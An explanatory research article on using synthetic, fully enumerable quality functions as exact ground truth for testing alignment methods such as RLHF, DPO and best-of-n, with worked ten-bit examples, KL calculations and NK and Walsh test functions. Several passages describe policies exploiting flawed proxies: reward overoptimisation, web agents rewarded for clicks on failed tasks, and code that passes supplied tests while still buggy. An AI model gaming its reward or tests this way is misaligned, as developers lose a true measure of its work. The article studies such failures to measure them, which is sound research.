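# Synthetic quality functions as ground truth for testing alignment methods

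## What a known quality function is for

A synthetic quality function is a formula or table, written by an experimenter, that gives the exact quality of every output a model can produce. Researchers use these functions to test alignment methods, which are training procedures meant to make a language model's outputs better by human standards. The method under test has no access to the function and receives only the kind of evidence it would get in practice, such as comparisons between pairs of outputs or scores from an imperfect judge. After training, the experimenter uses the function to measure how good the model's outputs have become.

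Nobody can do that last step for ordinary text. People have to read the outputs and judge which are better, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attributed the lack of careful measurements in their field to this expense. Estimating accurately what people prefer takes many labels, and detecting small effects takes more. With 2,500 votes, the standard error of a win rate near one half is one percentage point, so a method that truly wins 52% of comparisons is only two standard errors above 50%. A curve with fifty such points needs 125,000 votes.

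Collecting more votes reduces noise but doesn't correct mistakes that readers share. If most readers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a method that makes the model sound confident will look like a success, even with a million labels.

A defined quality function eliminates cost, noise and mistakes in scoring, because the score is correct by definition. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the alignment problem as the gap between what developers really want and the proxy the model learns from. When both are formulas, an experimenter can compute the gap by subtracting one score from the other. The drawback is that the function doesn't measure anything people care about. It might count the ones in a string of bits, for example, and a method that does well on such strings may still do badly on essays.

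### Outputs, policies and proxies

In a simple example, a model outputs strings of ten bits. Its output space, the set of all outputs it can produce, contains 1,024 strings. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs. (A chatbot has a separate distribution for each prompt, while the ten-bit model has, in effect, only one prompt.) The base policy is the policy before alignment training. Here it chooses each bit by a fair coin flip, so every string is equally likely.

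The quality function adds a point for each of the first seven ones in a string and subtracts a point for each one after that. The ones are like details in an answer, which improve it until there are too many. A string with seven ones scores 7, a string with ten ones scores 4, and the base policy averages 4.87.

The proxy is the imperfect score that the method optimises in place of the quality function. Suppose the judge's score is the number of ones, regardless of overstuffing. This proxy agrees with true quality on 968 of the 1,024 strings, so a spot check of ten random strings would miss the flaw more often than not.

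KL divergence measures, in nats, how far a new policy's output distribution has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the natural log of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. If the base policy chooses each of ten bits by coin flip, a policy that always starts with a one and flips coins for the rest doubles the probability of half the strings, so its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that writes only ten ones has a divergence of ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats. Alignment methods often penalise this divergence to preserve abilities of the base policy that developers want to keep. The penalty per nat is the weight β, so a small β means strong optimisation.

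### Three common methods

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model, a network that returns one number per output, so that the preferred outputs get higher numbers. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one output is a logistic function of the difference in underlying quality, so raters choose almost at random between outputs of nearly equal quality. The second step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them as a proxy for quality, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty of β for each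 nat of KL divergence from the base policy. Perfect optimisation would end at the tilted optimum, which is the base policy with each output's probability reweighted exponentially by its score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) explain how this works in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* At the tilted optimum, an output's gain in probability over the base policy determines its score, up to a constant shared by all outputs for the same prompt. One can therefore use the policy's own gains in place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Each training step increases the preferred output's lead over the rejected one, relative to its lead under the base policy. *DDO-RM* (2026) treats DPO as a strong baseline because it avoids the variance and engineering difficulty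 of online reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base policy, scores them with the proxy and keeps the highest scorer, with no training. A larger n means stronger optimisation. On the ten-bit strings, best-of-8 with the ones-counting proxy raises average quality from 4.87 to 6.30. Best-of-1,000 raises the average proxy score to 9.62 but lowers average quality to 4.38, which is below the base policy's 4.87. Both results are exact sums over the 1,024 strings, so they have no sampling error.

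### Four kinds of ground truth

Human ratings are the least exact ground truth and the closest to what developers want to know. Researchers can use them to compute, with an error bar, how often raters preferred one model's outputs to another's, but the result applies directly only to the outputs the raters read. Researchers also can't compute the best possible policy from ratings, so they can't tell whether a 60% win rate is close to the best achievable or far below it. Using a language model as the judge costs less, but it has the same limits and adds the judge's own errors.

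A gold reward model is a large learned scorer that the experimenter defines as the truth. Gao and colleagues used one with six billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. Razin and colleagues used a public reward model called ArmoRM in the same role. Such a scorer can easily rate any output, so the experimenter can check the proxy on the outputs that the policy produces after training. But a real language model has too many possible outputs to sum over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens. Averages therefore have to be estimated (Razin and colleagues sampled ten outputs per prompt), and the best policy stays unknown. The gold model is also a neural network trained on preference data, and when it gives a high score to a strange output, that output counts as good only because the experimenter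 defined the model's scores as the truth.

A verifier is a program that marks an output valid or invalid, for instance by running a test suite or comparing a final answer with the known one. Because it checks only validity, it makes no errors of taste, but it also cannot rank valid outputs by quality. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when at least two outputs are valid, infinitely many policies get a perfect score from a verifier. For example, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores the same as one that produces the full variety of correct answers.

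A program's score is also valid only for what its checks cover. *Alignment via Generalization* gives the example of optimised code that passes every supplied test and does very well on benchmarks but still has a bug on an untested input. Much depends on what the program inspects. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares three reward signals for agents that carry out tasks on websites: one based on visible changes such as clicks and form edits, one from a language model judging the rendered page, and one computed from the state of the site's backend. The signal based on visible changes gave high rewards for clicking and typing in runs that did not meet the task's requirements, so it greatly overestimated success. The backend signal tracked final success substantially better than the other two.

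The most exact ground truth combines a formula for quality with a complete list of possible outputs. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) had only the formula. The true reward was known, but the tasks were long and had continuous states, which made the optimal policy intractable to derive. The paper instead compared how the learned and true rewards ranked a set of trajectories. Dymetman had both the formula and the list. His outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first token equals its last. He could compute the training objective, its gradient and every distance between policies by going through all 27 sequences. His ground truth is a verifier, but the usual limits on what one can compute from a verifier don't apply to a space this small. Listing every output still gives no reason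 to think that the formula resembles natural quality, meaning how good real outputs are to people.

Han and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between realism and exact measurement by testing one method for choosing which pairs of outputs to label in three settings. In their first experiments, they know the true reward of every candidate, so they can report the trained policy's exact shortfall from the optimum. They then fine-tune GPT-2-large on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the score, and report how much the policy's score rises for a given KL divergence. In the last experiment, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4.1 acts as judge and they can report only a win rate. The method beats its simple rivals in every setting, which is encouraging, but only in the first setting can they measure how much room for improvement is left.

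### Questions that such an experiment can settle

When the best achievable policy is known, researchers can measure how far a method falls short of it by subtracting the quality of the method's policy from that of the best one. This measurement can be very fine. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) reports average shortfalls in units of one hundred-thousandth, over 5,000 paired repetitions per setting, and finds that its method cuts the shortfall by about 95% relative to a more pessimistic baseline. No panel of raters could detect a difference of that size. It may also be too small to matter, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

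A test's result depends on the quality function as well as on the method. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) introduced a task in which a small transformer must output its input tokens in reverse order. With ten positions and two tokens, there are 1,024 possible outputs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) ran variants of this task under two scoring rules. When each correct token earned credit, every method except PPO eventually reached 1% error. When credit stopped at the first wrong token, GRPO and PPO failed to converge on any of the four tasks within the training budget, and only the two newer methods succeeded. Testing with only the first rule would have made GRPO look much better.

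To check whether a method exploited the proxy, the experimenter plots proxy score and true quality together and looks for the point where they diverge, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. If every possible output is listed, the experimenter can also identify exactly which ones exploit the proxy. In the ten-bit example, these are the 56 strings with eight or more ones, and the experimenter can calculate how much probability the trained policy has moved onto each.

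Han and colleagues tracked the exact shortfall as the number of labelled comparisons grew. Choosing pairs according to how often the base policy produces them did poorly and hardly improved with more labels. Their own rule came very close to an ideal rule that uses the true answer to choose the pairs, a comparison that is possible only when the experimenter knows the truth. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, varied the number of training prompts between 7 and 22 and found that the shortfall shrank in proportion to one over the square root of that number, as their theory predicts. Their true reward is a weighted sum of features, and they warn that human preferences may be more complicated.

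A model can perform poorly for several reasons that are hard to distinguish from its performance alone. Li and colleagues bound the shortfall by three errors, which come from having only a sample of prompts, from imperfect optimisation, and from the difference between performance on the training prompts and on new ones. Dymetman distinguishes a model class that cannot represent the target from an optimiser that fails to find it. The objective can also be at fault. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when a certain implicit condition fails, RLHF's target policy does not minimise the DPO loss, so even perfect DPO training would produce a different policy.

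Razin and colleagues found a failure that would be very hard to diagnose without ground truth. They compressed their gold reward's scores while keeping every output in the same order. The compressed reward ranks all pairs correctly, whereas their ordinary reward models ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs correctly on the initial policy's own outputs. Yet the policy trained on the compressed reward improved significantly more slowly in true reward than policies trained on less accurate models. The compressed scores barely distinguished the outputs that the policy was likely to produce, so they gave the training algorithm very little signal. An engineer with only human ratings would have seen a weak policy and might well have blamed the reward model's accuracy, even though it ranked every pair correctly.

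## Choosing an output space and computing exact answers

Exact results in these experiments are sums over all possible outputs, so the experimenter first has to decide how many outputs to allow. A model that writes L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible outputs, a number that grows exponentially with L.

| Vocabulary | Length | Outputs | Pairs of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 351 |
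| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 |
| 4 | 8 | 65,536 | 2.1 billion |
| 20 | 4 | 160,000 | 12.8 billion |
| 50,000 | 2 | 2.5 billion | 3 × 10^18 |

The last row has a realistic vocabulary, but its outputs are only two tokens long. For twenty tokens, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the number of possible outputs as about 9.5 × 10^93. Experimenters therefore cut both the vocabulary and the length, so the outputs no longer look like language.

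An ordinary laptop can hold the quality, base probability and trained probability of up to about a million outputs in three arrays, and compute an average in a fraction of a second. Bigger lists are feasible if the computer only has to go through them once. In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023), a small GPT-2 model learned to write eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. The researchers then went through all 10^8 digit strings to confirm that their sampling method gave the right results.

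Training on exact gradients takes more computation because it repeats the sum at every step. Ten thousand steps over 65,536 outputs means scoring 655 million outputs. Shared prefixes reduce the work for a network that generates outputs token by token. With a four-token vocabulary and outputs of length eight, the next-token probabilities at 21,845 prefixes determine the probability of every output. DPO's exact loss can limit the output space further because it is a sum over pairs, which is easy to compute for 1,024 strings and slow for 65,536.

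Some quantities are hard to compute exactly even with only 1,024 outputs. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, studied soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). To compute its distribution exactly, they enumerated every possible combination of draws. Four draws can produce 330 combinations from their space of eight outputs, but 46 billion from 1,024 strings. In a second experiment, with 1,000 outputs, they estimated the KL divergence by sampling. Grouping outputs that share a score can make the exact calculation feasible again. If the 1,024 strings have only nine different scores, there are 495 combinations.

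### When dynamic programming replaces listing

Some sums over enormous spaces can be broken into small ones. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) contains the simplest case. Its base policy chooses each token independently, and the score is a sum with one term per token. Reweighting a whole output by exp(score/β) therefore means reweighting each token separately, so the tilted optimum also chooses its tokens independently. There are about 10^130 possible outputs of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 20, but computing the exact answer takes only 100 sums of 20 terms each.

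Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, let neighbouring tokens interact. Each token's probability depends on the previous token, and the score is a sum of terms, one for each adjacent pair. Their method builds a matrix by multiplying each transition probability by exp(pair score/β). It starts with a vector of ones at the end of the sequence and works backwards, multiplying the vector by the matrix once per step, so that each token's entry becomes the total weight of all possible continuations from that token. Averaging the entries at the first position, weighted by the base policy's first-token probabilities, gives Z, the sum that normalises the tilted optimum.

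The same vectors give the optimum's next-token probabilities. The probability of moving from token a to token b is the matrix entry for that move, times the weight of the continuations from b, divided by the weight of the continuations from a. The backward pass takes about 40,000 multiplications for a sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. The KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over prefixes sampled from the new policy, by the chain rule stated in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026).

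This technique is called dynamic programming, and it works when a short summary of the prefix contains everything required to compute the remaining base policy probabilities and the score. The summary can include a running count of ones, for example, and it has to include the first token if the score depends on whether the last token equals the first. A transformer's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so when the base policy is a trained transformer, the summary is the entire prefix and dynamic programming saves no computation. Listing every output also lets the experimenter change the quality function without working out a new recursion. When both methods are feasible, it is worth running both, because any difference beyond rounding error means there is a bug.

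### The ten-bit example

The quality function in the earlier ten-bit example depended only on the number of ones. A slightly richer function is more useful for the tests that follow. The ten-bit strings and the coin-flipping base policy stay the same. Let m be the number of ones among the first four bits. Let h be 1 if the last six bits are all ones, and 0 otherwise. The true quality is

q = m/4 − h.

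The first four bits represent four merits an answer may have, each worth a quarter of a point. The last six bits can encode a rare and serious defect, which subtracts a full point and which a flawed proxy could fail to penalize or even reward. The best strings score 1 and the worst scores −1.

Under the base policy, half of the first four bits are ones on average, which contributes 0.5. The defect appears in one string out of 64, which lowers average quality by about 0.0156. Base quality is therefore about 0.484, or exactly 496/1,024.

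### Deriving the tilted optimum

Write π₀(y) for the base policy's probability of output y, and q(y) for the output's quality. The normalising sum is

Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(q(y)/β),

where the sum runs over all outputs. The tilted optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(q(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To show that no policy does better, take logarithms in the second formula and solve for quality:

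q(y) = β [ln Z + ln π*(y) − ln π₀(y)].

The objective for any policy π is its average quality minus β times its KL divergence from π₀. Substituting the expression for q(y) makes the two terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves the identity that Dymetman uses:

objective(π) = β [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)].

The last term is the divergence of π from the tilted optimum π*. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique best policy. Its objective value is β ln Z, and any other policy falls short of this by β times its divergence from π*.

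In the ten-bit example with β = 0.25, the exponent q/β is m − 4h. Each one among the first four bits multiplies a string's weight by e, and the defect divides it by e^4. The two parts of the string don't interact, so

Z = ((1 + e)/2)^4 × (63 + e^−4)/64 = 11.76.

Each of the first four bits is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.7311. The chance of the defect falls from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 3,400. Average quality is 0.7308. The KL divergence from the base policy is average quality divided by β, minus ln Z, or 2.923 − 2.465 = 0.458 nats. The objective is therefore 0.7308 − 0.25 × 0.458 = 0.616, which matches β ln Z = 0.25 × 2.465.

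Rejection sampling provides another check, which doesn't use Z. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates the classical result that if outputs are drawn from the base policy and each is accepted with probability exp((score − maximum score)/β), the accepted outputs are exact samples from the tilted optimum. In the example, 21.5% of draws are accepted. As β shrinks, the rate falls towards the base policy's chance of producing a best string, which is 63 in 1,024, or about 6%. In a large space, where the base policy hardly ever produces a best output, almost every draw would be rejected. Anil and colleagues give this inefficiency as the reason practitioners turn to best-of-n.

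A policy can score nearly as well as the optimum and still differ from it substantially. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the optimum's KL budget and its average score is within ε of the optimum's, its divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. A shortfall of 0.01 therefore limits the divergence to 0.04 nats at β = 0.25, but only to 1 nat at β = 0.01, where two policies with nearly equal average scores may produce quite different strings.

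### Best-of-n without sampling

The distribution of best-of-n also has an exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base policy scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference,

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

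is the probability that the best score among the n draws equals y's score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that this is also the probability of returning y itself, provided that no two outputs have the same score. They call this assumption, together with the assumption of finitely many outputs, "fairly non-restrictive". That seems fair for a learned reward model, which returns long decimals. Simple formulas on small spaces nearly always produce ties, however, and the ten-bit quality function has only nine levels for 1,024 strings.

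| Quality | Strings | F | Probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 15 | 0.0146 | 0.00000005 |
| 0 | 64 | 0.0771 | 0.00004 |
| 0.25 | 252 | 0.3232 | 0.0109 |
| 0.5 | 378 | 0.6924 | 0.2189 |
| 0.75 | 252 | 0.9385 | 0.5459 |
| 1 | 63 | 1 | 0.2243 |

Here best-of-4 uses true quality as its score. Its average quality is 0.746, the sum of each level's quality times its probability in the last column. Applying the formula to each string separately, ignoring ties, gives every string the probability of its whole level, so the "probabilities" add up to about 237.

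The remedy is to divide each level's probability among its strings in proportion to their base probabilities. This matches what best-of-n does when it picks at random among tied draws, or when it keeps the first one drawn. An output's probability relative to the base policy is then

(F^n − (F⁻)^n) / (F − F⁻).

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, write the same ratio as a polynomial in F and F⁻. They also assume that distinct outputs have distinct scores, but with random tie-breaking the polynomial is correct without that assumption. They need this form because commercial models often return text without its probability, so they estimate F and F⁻ from a pool of extra samples. With a complete list of outputs, one can compute F and F⁻ by adding up base probabilities.

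The tie-breaking rule can change the KL divergence from the base policy without changing average quality. When best-of-4 breaks ties at random, the divergence is 0.576 nats and average quality is 0.746. If a program instead sorts the candidates by score and then by the string itself, and always keeps the last, average quality stays the same because the probability of each quality level is unchanged. The divergence rises to 0.636 nats because the sort order favors some strings over equally good ones.

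That second figure equals ln 4 − 3/4 to three decimal places. Much of the literature, including Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimisation, has used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a single fair coin flip where heads scores higher than tails, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the ten-bit example, the divergence can't exceed ln(1,024/63), or 2.79 nats. The formula passes that limit at n = 44 and gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists similar bounds for several other divergences.

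Beirami and colleagues also show when the formula is nearly right. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula differs from the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-4 on 1,024 equally likely strings, that bound would be 0.023 nats. The actual gap is 0.060 nats, which can exceed the bound because the theorem assumes distinct scores and as many as 378 strings share a score in this example. The formula can also be inaccurate for large models. On prompts with few likely answers, such as a question about the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found it loose for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model even at n of about 20.

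The error matters when methods are compared at equal KL divergence, as they usually are. The tilted optimum with a divergence of 0.576 has a β of about 0.218.

| Policy | Average quality | KL from base | Chance of the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.484 | 0 | 1 in 64 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.458 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.746 | 0.576 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Tilted optimum, β ≈ 0.218 | 0.758 | 0.576 | 1 in 6,100 |

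At equal divergence, best-of-4 falls short of the optimum by 0.0125. Using the formula's divergence of 0.636 would mean comparing best-of-4 with a tilted optimum of quality 0.771, which gives a shortfall of 0.025, twice the true one. The last column also shows how much two policies with similar averages can differ. Best-of-4 returns a defective string only if all four draws are poor, so it almost never does. The tilted optimum has a slightly higher chance of the defect but produces more merits for the same divergence.

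Several papers explain why best-of-n comes so close to the tilted optimum. Anil and colleagues show that when scores have a continuous distribution, best-of-n is a tilted optimum for a reshaped score that depends only on how an output ranks. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that best-of-n and the tilted optimum for the original score coincide exactly if the base policy's scores, measured down from the maximum, follow an exponential distribution with the right rate. Yang and colleagues prove that, with independent tokens and additive scores, the two methods' average scores become asymptotically equal as outputs get longer. These results apply to particular distributions or to long outputs, so in a small experiment it is safer to compute both policies than to substitute one for the other.

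### Choosing the base policy

A uniform base policy makes the arithmetic easy and every result simple to check by hand. It also makes the problem unusually favourable, because each good output is as probable as any other output. Real base models are far from uniform. Suppose each bit in the ten-bit example is a one with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. Base quality drops to 0.299. At β = 0.25, the tilted optimum has a quality of 0.538 and a divergence of 0.490 nats from the base policy, compared with 0.731 and 0.458 nats when the base policy is uniform. The defect also becomes much rarer, appearing in about 1 string in 1,400.

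Phan and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the base policy and the range of scores fixed and changing only which outputs received high scores. The tilted optimum stayed fairly close to the base policy when those outputs were already likely, but diverged from it much more at the same β when they were rare. The result of a test with one base policy and one arrangement of scores might therefore depend more on that arrangement than on the method.

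A β chosen for one base policy doesn't carry over to another either. For a verifier, Dymetman derives the β at which 90% of the tilted optimum's outputs are valid. This β is 0.23 if 10% of the base policy's outputs are valid, 0.45 if half are, and infinite, meaning no tilt, if 90% already are. He recommends thinking in terms of the target validity rate. For graded quality functions, fixing the KL divergence and solving for β, as in the comparison with best-of-4, serves a similar purpose.

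Random logits are a common compromise. The experimenter draws a random number for each possible next token after each prefix and converts the numbers into probabilities. Dymetman did this for his 27 sequences with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gave a mildly uneven base policy whose outputs were valid about 35% of the time, compared with 33% for a uniform policy. Larger standard deviations produce more uneven policies. Each draw gives only one of many possible base policies, so Dymetman repeated his experiment with other draws and got similar results. The weakness is that such a policy has no tendency to prefer good outputs, whereas a pretrained language model usually has some.

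A small trained network supplies that tendency. *Model-diff* (2024) used two GPT-2 models of different sizes, trained on 500,000 eight-digit sequences whose digit sums are divisible by 30. About 3.8 million of the 10^8 possible sequences meet this rule. After training, both models met it in 100.0% of the sequences they generated. Each sequence's probability can still be computed exactly by multiplying the network's next-token probabilities. But a network this well trained leaves almost no probability for the other 96 million sequences. If the quality function scores some of those highest, a method with a KL penalty can hardly reach them, and best-of-n will practically never draw one. An experimenter should therefore compute the best outputs' probability under the base model before blaming a method for missing them.

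### Sampling noise and memorisation

People who are used to large models tend to sample even when they have a complete list of outputs. In the ten-bit example, sampling would hide real differences. With 1,000 samples each from best-of-4 and the tilted optimum at equal divergence, the true quality difference of 0.0125 is only about 1.4 standard errors. The defect is even harder to see, because at β = 0.25 three out of four sets of 1,000 samples from the tilted optimum would contain no defective string.

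Estimating KL divergence from counts is worse, because the error is systematic. Suppose we draw 1,000 strings from the unchanged base policy, use their observed frequencies as probabilities and compute the divergence from the base policy. The true divergence is zero, but the expected estimate is about 0.59 nats, because many strings never appear and others appear two or three times. That error is larger than the tilted optimum's exact divergence of 0.458 nats. Computing the divergence from the network's own probabilities avoids this problem. When β is small, exp(q/β) can also overflow, which happens in double precision once q/β passes about 709. Subtracting the highest quality from every score before exponentiating prevents this and leaves the tilted optimum unchanged.

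A small space also makes it easy for a model to memorise the answers. If an experimenter labels 5,000 random pairs of ten-bit strings, each string appears in about ten comparisons, and the training data usually includes every string. The smaller network in *Model-diff*, with six layers and embeddings of size 64, has roughly 300,000 weights, far more than it would need to store a separate score for each of the 1,024 strings. The experimenter therefore can't learn from success on such a task how the method would treat outputs missing from the training data.

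The same 5,000 pairs would leave about 86% of the 65,536 strings in the 4^8 space unseen. Another option is to keep some strings out of the training data and report quality on them separately. *Model-diff* trained its networks on about 13% of the valid sequences, so their perfect validity couldn't have come from memorisation alone. Memorisation does no harm for some questions, such as which policy a training objective favours. The best model for that question is a plain table with one adjustable number per string, because it can represent every policy on the list.

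## Quality functions built from additive and interacting parts

A table with one number per string can represent any quality function, even 1,024 scores drawn at random. Random scores make a poor test because knowing one string's score doesn't help predict another's. A reward model trained on 900 of the strings can do no better than guess the average for the other 124.

A plain sum, with a fixed number of points for each bit that is a one, has the opposite problem. Eleven scores determine the whole function: the score of the all-zeros string and those of the ten strings with a single one. Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, complain that existing formulas for testing protein-design algorithms are so easy to optimise that researchers mostly use them to catch major bugs. Adding random noise to a sum didn't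 help much, because a standard genetic algorithm still optimised it easily. Harder and more informative functions have parts that interact, so that the value of one bit depends on others. (Motifs and logical rules are another way to build in interactions.)

### Pairwise interactions and parity

A pairwise function adds a term for every pair of bits to the plain sum:

f = c + Σ aᵢbᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ.

For ten bits, that makes one constant, ten single effects and 45 pair effects, or 56 numbers in all.

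Biologists call interactions between genes epistasis. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, define magnitude epistasis as an interaction that changes only the size of an effect, and sign epistasis as one that turns a benefit into a harm. The distinction also matters for quality functions. With sign epistasis, a confident tone might improve a correct answer but make a wrong one worse.

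Sign epistasis can produce several peaks. A peak is a string that scores higher than every string that differs from it in one bit. Suppose one bit sets British or American spelling in the first half of an answer, another bit sets it in the second half, and consistent answers score higher. Both consistent versions are peaks, and any route between them that changes one bit at a time passes through an inconsistent answer. A function without sign epistasis has only one peak.

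Whether peaks can trap a training method depends on the policy. A policy stored as a table can raise the probability of any string directly, without moving through neighbouring strings. If a policy chooses each bit independently, its average quality is linear in each bit's probability, and gradient ascent without a KL penalty can stop at any peak. A network that writes token by token probably falls between these two cases.

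Parity is the extreme case of interaction. A ten-bit string scores +1 if its number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Changing any one bit reverses the score, so 512 of the 1,024 strings are peaks. Someone who knows nine of the ten bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the score. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes a more general version, the p-spin functions, which add up many products of exactly p bits, with each bit coded as +1 or −1.

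Parity is hard only for a learner that builds up from simple effects. A program given the information that the score is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits could identify the subset from ten scores, one for each string with a single 1.

### Kauffman's NK functions

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a family of functions whose interactions an experimenter can increase gradually. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, used it to model how antibodies improve through mutation. A string has N bits, and each bit makes a contribution wᵢ that depends on its own value and on the values of K other bits. The score is the average contribution:

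W = (1/N) Σ wᵢ.

For each bit, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of values of the K + 1 bits that affect its contribution. With N = 10 and K = 2, 80 random numbers determine all 1,024 scores.

Kauffman and Weinberger give an example with N = 3 and K = 2. The contributions for the string 100 are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which average to a score of 0.83, the highest of the eight strings. The string 111 is also a peak, because it scores 0.70 and its neighbours score 0.40, 0.53 and 0.63. A search that starts at 011 and accepts only improving single-bit changes moves to 111 and stops there.

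When K = 0, each bit has one better value regardless of the rest, so there is a single peak. When K = N − 1, every contribution depends on the whole string, so the scores of different strings are independent, as in a random table. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) gives a short argument for the expected number of peaks in that case. A string is a peak if its score is higher than those of its N neighbours. Since all N + 1 scores are independent, this happens with probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), or about 93 for N = 10. The count varies between random draws with a standard deviation of about six.

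For values of K in between, *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (2013) expresses the expected number of peaks as 2^N times the probability that a random string scores higher than all its neighbours, which can be computed numerically if the scores are roughly normal. Kauffman and Weinberger counted peaks by simulation. For N = 16, they found an average of 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. At K = 15 they found 4,370, although the formula gives 3,855, and they wrote that the reasons for the difference were unclear. Chance can't explain it, because an average over their ten functions should vary by only about 13, so the simulation was probably at fault. Today the peaks are easy to count directly by comparing each of the 65,536 strings with its 16 neighbours.

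A single random draw can also be very unrepresentative. Durrett and Limic simulated 1,000 functions with N = 96 and K = 1, and the number of peaks ranged from 128 to more than 32 million. A method may do well on one NK function because that draw was easy, so an experimenter should repeat the test on many.

Raw scores at different values of K aren't comparable either. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with N = 96, searches that accepted only single-bit improvements ended at an average score of 0.66 for K = 0, 0.71 for K = 2 and 0.58 when every bit affected every other. The 0.66 was the best possible score, because there is only one peak when K = 0, but the 0.71 may have been well short of the best. If the space is small enough to enumerate, the experimenter can avoid this problem by computing the best score and reporting how far each search fell short of it.

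### The Walsh expansion

One can write any function on bit strings as a sum of interactions. Code each bit as xᵢ = +1 for a one and −1 for a zero. Then

f(x) = Σ a_S χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^N subsets S of the bits, and χ_S(x) is the product of the xᵢ in S. This is the Walsh expansion, the counterpart of a Fourier series for bit strings. The number of bits in S is the order of the interaction. The order-zero coefficient is the average score, the order-one coefficients describe single bits, and the order-two coefficients describe pairs. Each coefficient is an average over all strings:

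a_S = 2^−N Σ f(x) χ_S(x).

*SBN Explorer* (2026), a study of Boolean networks, points out that interactions of every order can be identified exactly when the score of every string is known. In larger spaces, there are too many coefficients (2^N) to compute. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) describes a check that requires less computation: fitting a regression with single and pairwise terms and measuring how much variance it explains.

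If all strings are equally likely, the products χ_S are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding order zero. Each order's share of the variance is the sum of its own squared coefficients divided by that total. The order-one share is also the R² of the best linear fit, the fraction of variance that the fit explains. Greene (2023), in *A Primer for the Walsh transform*, confirmed this on eight scores for three-bit strings. The order-one share was 93%, and a standard regression program gave the same R² to the last digit.

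A plain sum has all its variance at order one, and parity on ten bits has all of it at order ten. For NK functions, Neidhart and colleagues showed that order j's share of the variance is proportional to the number of ways to choose j bits from K + 1. At K = 2, the shares for orders one to three are 43%, 43% and 14%.

Functions measured in nature also combine terms of different orders. Neidhart and colleagues calculated each order's share in several sets of biological measurements. A sum plus a random table fitted the growth rates of yeast strains well, while those of a fungus also required pairwise interactions. A mixture is therefore a sensible default for a synthetic function, though growth rates are weak evidence about the quality of text.

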